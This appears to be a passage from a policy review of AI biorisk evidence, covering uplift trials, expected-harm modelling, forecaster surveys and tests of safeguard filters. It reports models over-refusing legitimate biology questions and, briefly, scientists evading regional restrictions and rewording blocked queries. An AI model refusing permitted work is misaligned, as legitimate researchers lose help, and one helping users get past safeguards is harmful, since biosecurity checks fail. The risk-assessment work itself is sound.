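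Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a trial in which 20 participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Each participant could use only Beam, the company's new model, or only Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another developer. This comparison can show whether Beam is more dangerous than a model people can already download, which is a reasonable question before a release. But because the trial had no internet-only group, it can't measure uplift as researchers usually define it.

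Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, though it acknowledges that the sample was small, that one outlier had a large influence and that the result was not statistically significant. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the trial had no group working without a model and so cannot show whether the two models are equally harmless or equally harmful.

### Developers' trials with experts

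Anthropic has published the most trials with human participants, reporting them in system cards, the documents that developers release alongside new models. Its 2025 results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came from a written planning task with eight to ten people per group. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the Sonnet 4 group scored 1.70 times as high. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants had PhD-level training and a harder virology task, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group.

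Anthropic designs most of its biology tests to rule danger out. A low score shows that a model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous, while a high score means only that the test can no longer rule danger out. Anthropic acknowledges in its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that this had happened to most of the automated tests for its higher danger level. The company therefore relied on trials with people and on the opinions of biodefence specialists.

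In one of these trials, participants with Opus 4.6 did about twice as well as controls on a task requiring creative biology, though the experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, on virology protocols, groups with the model made significantly fewer critical errors. The specialists found the model useful for summarising research and brainstorming, but noticed that it presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence.

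For the trials with people, Anthropic used an earlier version of Opus 4.6 with its safeguards removed, because such trials take too long to run on the final version. It argues that the two versions were about equally capable because they did similarly well on the automated tests. Similar scores are weak evidence if the tests are saturated, since two models can both score near the maximum even when one is more capable.

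The trial for Claude Mythos Preview, later in 2026, produced the clearest effect on experts. Among its 33 participants, those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference. The ratio of about 1.7 is lower than for Opus 4 or Opus 4.5, but this does not show that Mythos Preview helped less. The trials used different tasks, and with a control score of 0.37, the highest possible ratio was 2.7. The gap of 27 percentage points is easier to interpret, and developers should always publish both groups' scores along with the ratio.

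Experts judged that even the best plans in the Mythos Preview trial were not fully workable. Plans like these can still have a high average score because markers give credit for each correct part, while a single critical error makes a protocol fail. For example, if a plan has 20 necessary steps and a writer gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the average score is 90% but only 12% of plans are free of errors. At 95% per step, the average score rises only to 95%, but the share of error-free plans triples to 36%. Partial-credit scores can therefore make today's plans look more dangerous than they are and understate how quickly the danger is growing.

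OpenAI and Google seem to have relied more on benchmarks for their recent models. Both have reported that their models beat virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find faults in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, while human experts scored 54%.

All of these expert trials were paper exercises. By May 2026 nobody had published a wet-lab uplift trial with trained biologists, and none appears to have come out since. This may be the most important gap in the evidence, because experts can already do the bench work that most of Active Site's novices failed at, and they are better able to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that state programmes might gain relatively less because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

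### A pilot study at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a small wet-lab trial before Active Site published its results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

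Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 26% of the time (Fisher's exact test). After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the total without it as three of five, but describes only one extra success in that group, which would make two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what these people could have done alone.

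The pilot was more informative about how people use models in a laboratory. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of where people fail and what the model contributed. Such records are valuable, as the reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks showed. But a regulator who has to defend a decision needs to know whether a difference could be due to chance, and detailed observation of ten people cannot establish that.

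They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such tasks work well if the model has a very large effect, but otherwise there are too few successes to compare, as happened at Active Site. They suggest splitting the work into segments so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next, which is a good way to limit this problem.

### The results side by side

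The table includes Active Site's trial for comparison. A dash marks a detail that published summaries of the trial leave out.

| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Safeguards | Result (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plan on paper | Internet | On | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers on stages of an attack | Internet | Reduced in one version | Accuracy up 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant after correction |
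| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 novices per group | Written plan | No model | — | 2.53 times the control score; no interval |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | PhD-level biologists | Written virology protocol | Internet | — | 1.97 times the control score; no interval |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | — | Creative biology on paper | No model | Off | About twice the control score; no interval |
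| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written protocol | Internet | — | 0.64 against 0.37; significant |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Questions, programming and planning | Internet | On | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 novices (biology only) | Attack plan on paper | Internet | Pre-release model | No material uplift in biology |
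| Reflection, 2026 | 20 novices | Laboratory plan on paper | Another model | — | Not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Wet-lab work, three days | Internet | On | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Wet-lab work, eight weeks | Internet | Classifiers off | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

### Why the results disagree

The sharpest contrast is between the written problems in the SecureBio and Scale AI study and the laboratory work in Active Site's trial. Both used models from mid-2025, so progress in AI cannot explain it. Their intervals just fail to overlap. Active Site's ends at 2.62 and the other begins at 2.63. (One is a risk ratio and the other an odds ratio, but the two are nearly equal when success is as rare as it was in Active Site's trial.)

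The need for hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. If models tripled the number of people who knew what to do, and the same share of them succeeded in the lab as before, the number who succeeded would triple too.

The difficulty of finding the answer elsewhere probably matters as much. Novices with a search engine got only about 5% of the written problems right, which left a lot of room for a model to help. Active Site's tasks used standard techniques that many online videos and guides explain, and more than half of its control group managed cell culture without a model. In the long virology exercise, the advantage of having a model disappeared when everyone received the key paper. If this is right, models help most where good instructions are hard to find, and a laboratory trial of textbook techniques will underestimate how much they help with obscure ones.

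Differences in the comparison group make the results even harder to compare. Most of the studies compare a model with the internet, but Reflection compares one model with another. Anthropic says it judges the danger from Opus 4.6 against the tools available in 2023, whereas a control group recruited in 2026 searches an internet that contains much AI-written text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies, and recommends that future trials measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

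Refusals also change what a trial measures. RAND's teams used models that sometimes refused to help, so its result reflects both the models' knowledge and their refusals. In the long virology exercise, two of the four models that SecureBio and Scale AI tested on their own refused most or all of the requests. The team scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average even though a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

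Saturation most affects the tests that are cheapest to run. Once models are near the top of a benchmark, a better model cannot score much higher, so the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. A badly chosen pass mark can have the same effect. One of Amazon's criteria is whether more than 70% of the plans involved at least one technical instruction from the model. A program checks this by searching for words such as "procedure" together with scientific terms. Almost any conversation about science would qualify, and in biology 96% did.

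Finally, the experts who judge the plans can disagree. Amazon asked two kinds of specialist how likely each biology plan was to cause mass casualties. For plans written with the model, the estimates averaged 2.6% among scientific experts and 19.6% among experts on terrorist operations. Amazon set its threshold at 4%, based on past plots. Its rule was to use the lower of the two averages, so biology passed this criterion. It would have failed if Amazon had used the higher average or the midpoint between the two.

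## From measured uplift to an estimate of harm

A regulator who learns that a model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task still doesn't know how many deaths to expect from its release. Analysts usually bridge the gap by multiplying four numbers for each type of actor, such as lone novices, trained biologists or state laboratories, and adding up the results:

added expected harm per year = attempts per year × baseline chance of success × (uplift ratio − 1) × harm per success

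Expected harm is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, although nobody dies in 99 years out of 100.

Attempts per year means the number of people or groups who seriously try to make a biological weapon each year. The public evidence is a short list of known plots, which leaves out those that attackers abandoned and those that police kept quiet. The baseline chance of success is the share of attempts that would work without help from a model. The control group in a laboratory trial gives some idea of this chance for one part of an attack, but nobody has measured it for a whole attack.

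The uplift ratio is the risk ratio from a trial, and researchers can measure it, at least for harmless stand-in tasks. The formula subtracts 1 because a ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. Harm per success usually means deaths. Natural epidemics provide plenty of data on this, though an engineered epidemic could be milder or much worse.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) rates the evidence for a similar set of inputs. He considers the evidence good for the number of people with the education and money to try, and for how deadly epidemics are. He considers it weak for how many people could do the laboratory work, how many would want to, and how likely a released virus is to spread.

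The sum over types of actor matters because a ratio measured on novices may not hold for other actors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends modelling the types separately. Lone actors mainly gain information and still have to do the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills to turn the same information into practical ability. Laboratory insiders may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

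The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If success becomes easier, more people might make the attempt, and each new attempt adds its whole chance of success, including the chance it would have had without the model.

### A worked example with invented inputs

Suppose there is one attempt a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success without a model, and a success kills a million people. These invented figures give a baseline of 10,000 expected deaths a year.

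For the ratio, take 1.42, which Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task when they pooled the results of Active Site's trial. The model then adds 1 × 0.01 × 0.42 × 1,000,000 = 4,200 expected deaths a year. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the answer could be anything from 2,600 fewer deaths to 16,200 more. (There would be fewer deaths if the model's bad advice ruined attempts that would otherwise have worked.)

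The table shows what happens when the number of attempts, the baseline chance or both change tenfold.

| Attempts per year | Baseline chance | Added deaths at 0.74 | Added deaths at 1.42 | Added deaths at 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −2,600 | 4,200 | 16,200 |
| 0.1 | 1% | −260 | 420 | 1,620 |
| 1 | 10% | −26,000 | 42,000 | 162,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | −26 | 42 | 162 |
| 10 | 10% | −260,000 | 420,000 | 1,620,000 |

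The added harm rises about fourfold from the middle of the trial's interval to the top, but 10,000-fold when the attempts and the baseline both go from their low values to their high ones. A tenfold error in either direction is quite possible for each of those two inputs, so even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty.

Uncertainty in the trial's ratio affects whether the model is estimated to add deaths at all. Uncertainty about the number of attempts and the baseline chances affects only the size of the estimate, because neither can be negative.

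The assumption about new attempts can matter as much as the ratio. If the model in the first row also led 50% more people to try, there would be 1.5 attempts a year, each with a 1.42% chance of success. Expected deaths would be 21,300, which is 11,300 more than without the model. The new attempts nearly triple the added harm, and no uplift trial measures whether a model causes them.

### From one task to a whole attack

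The ratio of 1.42 is an estimate for one laboratory task, but the example applies it to an entire attack. An attack needs many steps to go right. If three steps are independent and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.42, the ratio for all three is 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or about 2.9. The added toll in the example would then rise from 4,200 to about 18,600.

The uncertainty compounds as well. The combined ratio would be about 0.4 if the true ratio at every step were 0.74, and about 18 if it were 2.62.

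A step where the model doesn't help can cancel the gain from earlier steps, depending on who can complete it. Suppose 1,000 people try, and 10 of them complete the first three steps without a model and 29 with one. The fourth step takes unusual skill, which only five of the 1,000 have. If all five are among the 10 who needed no help with the first three steps, five people succeed either way, and the ratio for the whole attack is 1.

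But if anyone who reaches the fourth step has a one-in-ten chance of completing it by luck, about three people succeed with the model and one without it. The ratio is still 2.9, but the model adds only two successes instead of 19. If nobody can complete the fourth step, the model adds no successes.

The same people tend to do well at several steps, so multiplying the ratios probably overstates the combined effect. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for their three core tasks together, far below 2.9 and slightly below the figure for a single task.

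Operations outside the laboratory could be one such bottleneck. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. According to Transformer, the toll could have reached the hundreds or thousands if the cult had worked out how to release it properly. Most evaluations test the laboratory stages of a biological attack, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood. A model that is good at logistics might remove a bottleneck that laboratory trials do not test.

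### Who tries, and how often

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic on purpose, but this is only weak evidence about the yearly risk. With a risk of 6% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years. The record therefore rules out yearly risks much above 6%, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

The historical record doesn't show why biological attacks are so rare, because a lack of intent and a lack of skill would both keep them rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. If that is the main reason, a capable model would change little. If lack of skill has held back the few who do want to, a capable model could raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

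Righetti uses several methods to estimate how many people would try. A database of plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti also draws on an analysis of a separate database by Rose Hadshar, who found about two science graduates who might have switched to a virus that can cause an epidemic. From this evidence he derives a rate of roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. He gets a rate about ten times higher by assuming that such attempts are as common as known plots to assassinate US presidents. The forecasters he consulted gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates, and he thinks whoever gave the highest answer may have misread the question.

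Public records could miss most attempts. For one toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which would be over 30 times the public rate. Motives also rise and fall over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to next year.

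Persistence also matters, because someone who gives up after a month rarely gets far. Righetti used terrorist case studies and surveys to estimate how long people would keep going, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those who put in one month, he expects about a third to last three months and 8% to last a year. By this estimate, about half would stop within eight weeks, the length of Active Site's trial. So most would-be attackers would quit early, and a model would have to help them quickly to make much difference.

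#### Anthropic's blocked cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 is the most detailed public evidence so far of skilled people seeking help that a developer considered dangerous. The company banned the accounts behind the report's five biological cases. Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that the company did not name the researchers, their institutions, their countries or the agents involved, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended.

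In one case from May, a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would have engineered a mosquito-borne virus to become more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such experiments can contribute to vaccines but can also produce more dangerous viruses. Anthropic could tell that the work would take place at a military institute, but Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone planned to turn the results into a weapon. The company blocked the work anyway because it considered the possible harm from missing a real weapons effort too great.

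Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Anthropic's own claim is much weaker, since it says it could not determine the purpose of the research. It does say that the scientists evaded its regional restrictions and disguised what they were working on. That is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to evade those restrictions to use it at all, and one whose legitimate questions keep getting blocked has a reason to reword them.

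None of this gives a number of attempts per year. Anywhere from none to all five of the cases could be weapons projects. They are still a reason to worry more about trained scientists in well-equipped institutions, whom an estimate limited to lone attackers leaves out.

### GovAI's estimate

Righetti's report is the most complete published attempt to estimate deaths from a trial result. It covers one threat, in which up to five people, without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six inputs: how many people have the education and money, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share of those could also do it in the real world, how many would try, how likely the virus is to spread, and how many people would die.

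He then considers a scenario in which a trial finds that models enable another 10% of science graduates to make a moderately difficult virus within three months, and in which models also help people write satisfactory plans for the rest of the attack. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow where this scenario changes them.

| Input | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
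|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could also do it in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The report's summary labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculations use it as the share who succeed. For all three groups, Righetti assumes a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

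He combines the inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times to produce a range of results. The number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because the newly capable people are mostly graduates and others who, he estimates, are less likely to try than PhDs. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He does not account for any new safeguards, which would lower these figures.

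The 90% intervals for the chance of an epidemic are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year at present and 0.15% to about 13% in the scenario. Their overlap does not mean the scenario might be harmless, because the two calculations share most of their uncertain inputs. Someone who expects many attempts, for example, gets a high figure in both.

Nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption that more people would try once success became easier. If the rates of trying stay the same and only the table's other numbers change, the risk rises to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Righetti acknowledges how much such interactions matter. In his simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

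Righetti's "expected deaths" are also lower than a decision-maker should use. They are medians of the simulated results, while an expected value is a mean, and rare but very large results pull the mean up. If the present-day results are roughly log-normal, the long-tailed shape he assumes for several inputs, their 90% range of 146 to 35,000 implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times his figure of 2,000.

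#### Putting the trial into GovAI's model

The scenario involves far more uplift than Active Site found, multiplying graduates' laboratory success rate by 11. Active Site's results were compatible with a rise of at most about seven percentage points, on tasks that were in some ways easier. The models of mid-2025 would therefore very probably not have met the threshold. The comparison is loose because most of Active Site's participants were still undergraduates, and they had eight weeks instead of the scenario's three months.

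A more modest calculation uses the ratio of 1.42 in Righetti's model and leaves the number of people who try unchanged. If language models help only graduates and others, the risk rises by about 11%, from 0.15% to roughly 0.17% a year. If they help PhDs just as much, the risk rises by 42%, to about 0.21%.

On Righetti's central estimates, PhDs account for about three quarters of the present risk, despite being the smallest group. No published wet-lab trial has measured how much models help them. A trial that did so would therefore improve this estimate more than another trial of novices, unless the novices turned out to gain a great deal.

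#### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year in the same scenario, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti takes this as broad support, but it is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read his draft, including his figures, before giving their own.

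The reviewers also disagreed more than their close medians suggest. For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, so at least one of them must have been overconfident. The specialists' median estimate for the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen when each figure is the median of a different set of answers, and it is a reason not to do further arithmetic with group medians.

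GovAI's web summary of the report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The full report gives a rise from 0.15% to 1.05% and 12,000 additional deaths. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but anyone quoting the estimate should say which version they are using.

### What forecasters expect

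Another approach is to ask people directly how likely a disaster is, instead of estimating the inputs separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

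The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

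When people estimate the risk in a world where AI passes a test early, they also imagine that AI has advanced quickly in other ways. Their estimate includes the effects of those other advances, so the extra 1.2 percentage points are not the effect of the ability itself, and passing the test does not establish that the risk is 1.5%.

The median expert also put the risk lower if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%) than if it passed a written test (1.5%), even though making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about one. The gap may be noise, but it suggests that these conditional estimates are too rough to rank dangers by. Experts also thought that model safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the 1.25% back down to 0.4%.

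Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters during Active Site's trial, after o3 had matched the virologists. The forecasters' median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. This is only a partial check, because the respondents were different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Even so, if experts really believed that a result like o3's meant a fivefold rise in risk, one would expect the later figure to be higher.

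The same survey shows how forecasters connect uplift to harm. In the hypothetical repeat of the trial where 25% of novices succeed with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If novices posed all of the danger, the formula would multiply 0.3% by five, giving 1.5%. The forecasters' estimate is consistent with novices posing about a third of the danger. In that case, the novices' share would grow from 0.1% to 0.5% while the remaining 0.2% stayed the same.

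The same split also fits their answer to a more extreme case. They put the risk at 1.3% if half the novices succeeded, and the split gives 1.2%. This doesn't prove that they reasoned this way. They may have thought that novices would fail at some later step, or that most large outbreaks would begin with an accident at a professional laboratory. Either way, they seem to believe that much of the risk doesn't depend on what novices can do.

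The forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately gave lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards. There were only 15 of them, and accurately predicting a trial may be weak evidence that someone can predict an epidemic.

### Newer risk models

Attempts to build such models for AI are recent. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI required an assessment of how AI could increase biological risk. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) describes quantitative and qualitative methods for such an assessment.

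*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. It divides a novice's attack into four stages and simulates them as Righetti's model does. A score per incident is useful for comparing two language models, because the number of attackers, though unknown, is the same for both. On its own, it can't be used to estimate how many people releasing a model would kill in a year. The paper adds a cumulative score for that purpose, which again requires an estimate of the number of attempts.

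*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a method for making risk estimates easier to update. The method pairs each input to the estimate with a measure of model ability, such as a benchmark score. Experts then estimate the input's value at several levels of that measure, giving a best guess and a range for each. When a new model comes out, analysts can look up its score and read off the estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

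This lookup would suit regulators who have days to assess a release. But its accuracy depends on the experts' original guesses about what a benchmark score means for an attacker, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that such guesses are unreliable. The estimate would also stop rising once the benchmark was saturated, however much the next model improved.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies a similar approach to cyberattacks. It separates three ways AI can add to the harm: attackers succeed more often, launch more attacks or reach different targets. Biological estimates could use the same distinction, since trials measure only the first. The team also used language models to simulate experts and compared their estimates with those of real experts. Simulated estimates are cheap and unaffected by fatigue, but they add no new information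 about attackers, and agreement among them could mean only that the models learned from the same texts.

### The argument over false precision

Some researchers think that numbers like these do more harm than good. A figure such as 14,000 deaths a year looks like a measurement, and people will quote it without its range of 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti himself notes that analysts with similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions. If the structure of a model doesn't determine the answer, the result mostly reflects the modeler's initial beliefs.

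Events also cannot show within a useful time who was right. If the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, there is a 98.5% chance of ten years without one. At 1.05%, the chance is still 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore hardly distinguish between the two estimates, although one is seven times the other. People who estimate this risk do not get the daily feedback that helps weather forecasters improve.

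Some staff at Anthropic, a company that makes these decisions, share the objection. Anthropic calls harm from AI and biology a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario. In a footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it says its staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

A decision-maker can't avoid having a model. A company that releases a system without a numerical estimate has still judged that the combination of attackers, success rates and deaths is acceptable. If it doesn't write down the assumptions behind that judgement, nobody else can point to the one that is wrong. With Righetti's table, a critic who thinks 0.3 attempts per million PhDs is ten times too high can change that number and see how the estimate changes. In the online discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a modeller makes the same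 argument against simply asking experts for the final figure, saying that an explicit structure "makes disagreements clear" and shows how much each input contributes to the total.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical paper, argues against basing policy on assessments that lack theoretical validity, but also asks for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm. A formula with named inputs is one way to give such an account, whether or not anyone trusts the total.

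The reply is a convincing case for writing the assumptions down, but a much weaker one for relying on the total. Multiplying six uncertain numbers gives a result that can be wrong by a factor of 100, and a regulator should not ban a model because one analyst estimates 14,000 deaths when another reasonable analyst would get 1,400. Comparing models is safer, because if two models differ only in uplift, the number of attempts and the harm per success cancel out. Analysts can then say with some confidence that one model adds three times as much risk as the other, even when they don't know whether that means 30 deaths a year or 30,000.

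The breakdown also shows who could reduce the uncertainty. Trials can improve the estimates of laboratory success, and tests of DNA suppliers' screening can show how hard the materials are to get. Outside researchers have a harder time studying how many people try, but Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to narrow the estimate with unpublished information. For example, an intelligence service that knew how many plots the public databases miss could correct a thirtyfold error.

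## Safeguards, open-weight models and the risk that remains

The expected-harm formula uses an uplift ratio, which has two values for a model with safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards off shows how much it could help if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, and therefore how strong the safeguards need to be. Testing the model as customers use it shows how much of that help still gets through.

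Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with only the internet, 15% with the unprotected model and 6% with the released version, which has safeguards. The safeguards then remove nine of the ten percentage points the model would add. A regulator who saw only the 6% couldn't distinguish this model from a weak one that needs no safeguards, although only this model would become dangerous if its safeguards failed. If the regulator saw only the 15%, a developer with excellent safeguards would look the same as one with none.

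A trial could measure both by giving a third group the protected model. The approximation used earlier for Active Site's trial puts the number needed to distinguish 5% from 15% at about 110 people per group, but the number needed to distinguish 5% from 6% at about 6,400. Better safeguards leave a smaller effect, which takes more people to detect. Evaluators mostly rely on cheaper substitutes, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses.

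Safeguards can block most attempts and still leave most of the risk. Biology PhDs would make only about 2% of attempts but account for about three quarters of the risk, on Righetti's central estimates. If a model raised everyone's chances of success by the same proportion, safeguards that stopped everyone except the PhDs would block about 98% of attempts but remove only about a quarter of the added risk.

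### Measuring uplift with safeguards in place

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026) proposes a way to measure both what safeguards achieve and how much they hinder legitimate users. The study had no human participants, so "uplift" here means a change in benchmark results. The method measures four things separately: accuracy on ordinary biology questions, correct answers to hazardous ones, the share of legitimate questions that the safeguards interfere with, and selectivity.

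Selectivity is the share of risky questions stopped minus the share of harmless questions on similar topics stopped. A system that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. (A question counts as stopped if the user gets a warning, a cut answer or a refusal.)

Many products put an outside filter on top of a model that already refuses some requests. Mahato therefore splits the result in two:

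total selectivity = selectivity of the model provider's own refusals + selectivity added by the outside filter

The split prevents a filter from getting credit for requests that never reached it. It also shows the minimum interference with legitimate questions, because an outside filter can't reverse the provider's refusals. Mahato set a limit of 20% on this interference. On one set of legitimate questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and its Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, so no added filter could have brought either within the limit. Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

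The main test combined each of two models, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three outside filters. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus 4.5. One used a Gemini model as the filter, and the other used fixed rules about the wording of answers. Mahato then tried these two combinations on 104 new pairs of questions, each with one the model should answer and one it should refuse. The table compares them with Opus 4.5 alone.

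| | First test (47 pairs): risky stopped | First test: harmless stopped | Second test (104 pairs): risky stopped | Second test: harmless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 100% | 44.7% | 88.5% | 29.8% |
| With the Gemini filter | 100% | 48.9% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| With the rule-based filter | 100% | 44.7% | 91.3% | 29.8% |

Almost all the selectivity came from Opus 4.5 itself. In the first test, it refused every risky question before any reached the filters, so the test couldn't show whether the filters would have caught them. The Gemini filter stopped two additional harmless questions in that test, but only because it gave malformed replies, which the scoring rules counted against it. In the second test, both combinations failed the 20% limit by a wide margin.

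The two combinations stopped nearly half of the harmless questions in the table but still passed the first test, because Mahato had applied the 20% limit to a different set, LAB-Bench, which covers ordinary research tasks. On new questions from LAB-Bench, one combination stopped 3.7% and the other stopped none. How much a safeguard appears to hinder legitimate work therefore depends heavily on which users the test includes. Someone doing routine molecular biology might hardly notice safeguards that make a model almost useless to a virologist. A developer that reports only an average over all users will hide this difference.

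Most people who ask borderline questions mean no harm, so the percentages alone understate the burden on legitimate users. Suppose one borderline question in 10,000 comes from an attacker. At the rates for Opus 4.5 alone in the second test, the safeguards would stop about 3,000 legitimate questions for each attacker's question they caught. Regulators should know this ratio, even though stopping that many legitimate questions may be justified to prevent an epidemic.

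A redacted answer can still contain the dangerous part, so Mahato also tried to check what remained after filtering. He used language models as judges and tested them on answers he had altered in known ways. They identified the direction of the change only 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%, so he drew no conclusion about whether filters remove dangerous content.

He does not claim to have measured a reduction in biological risk. The outside filters were experimental, and a planned replication with another company's model did not happen because the model was unavailable. The study is still useful as a template because it sets the acceptable downside in advance and shows which layer produced the effect. The 20% limit is a policy judgement, and none of the six combinations would have met a 10% limit.

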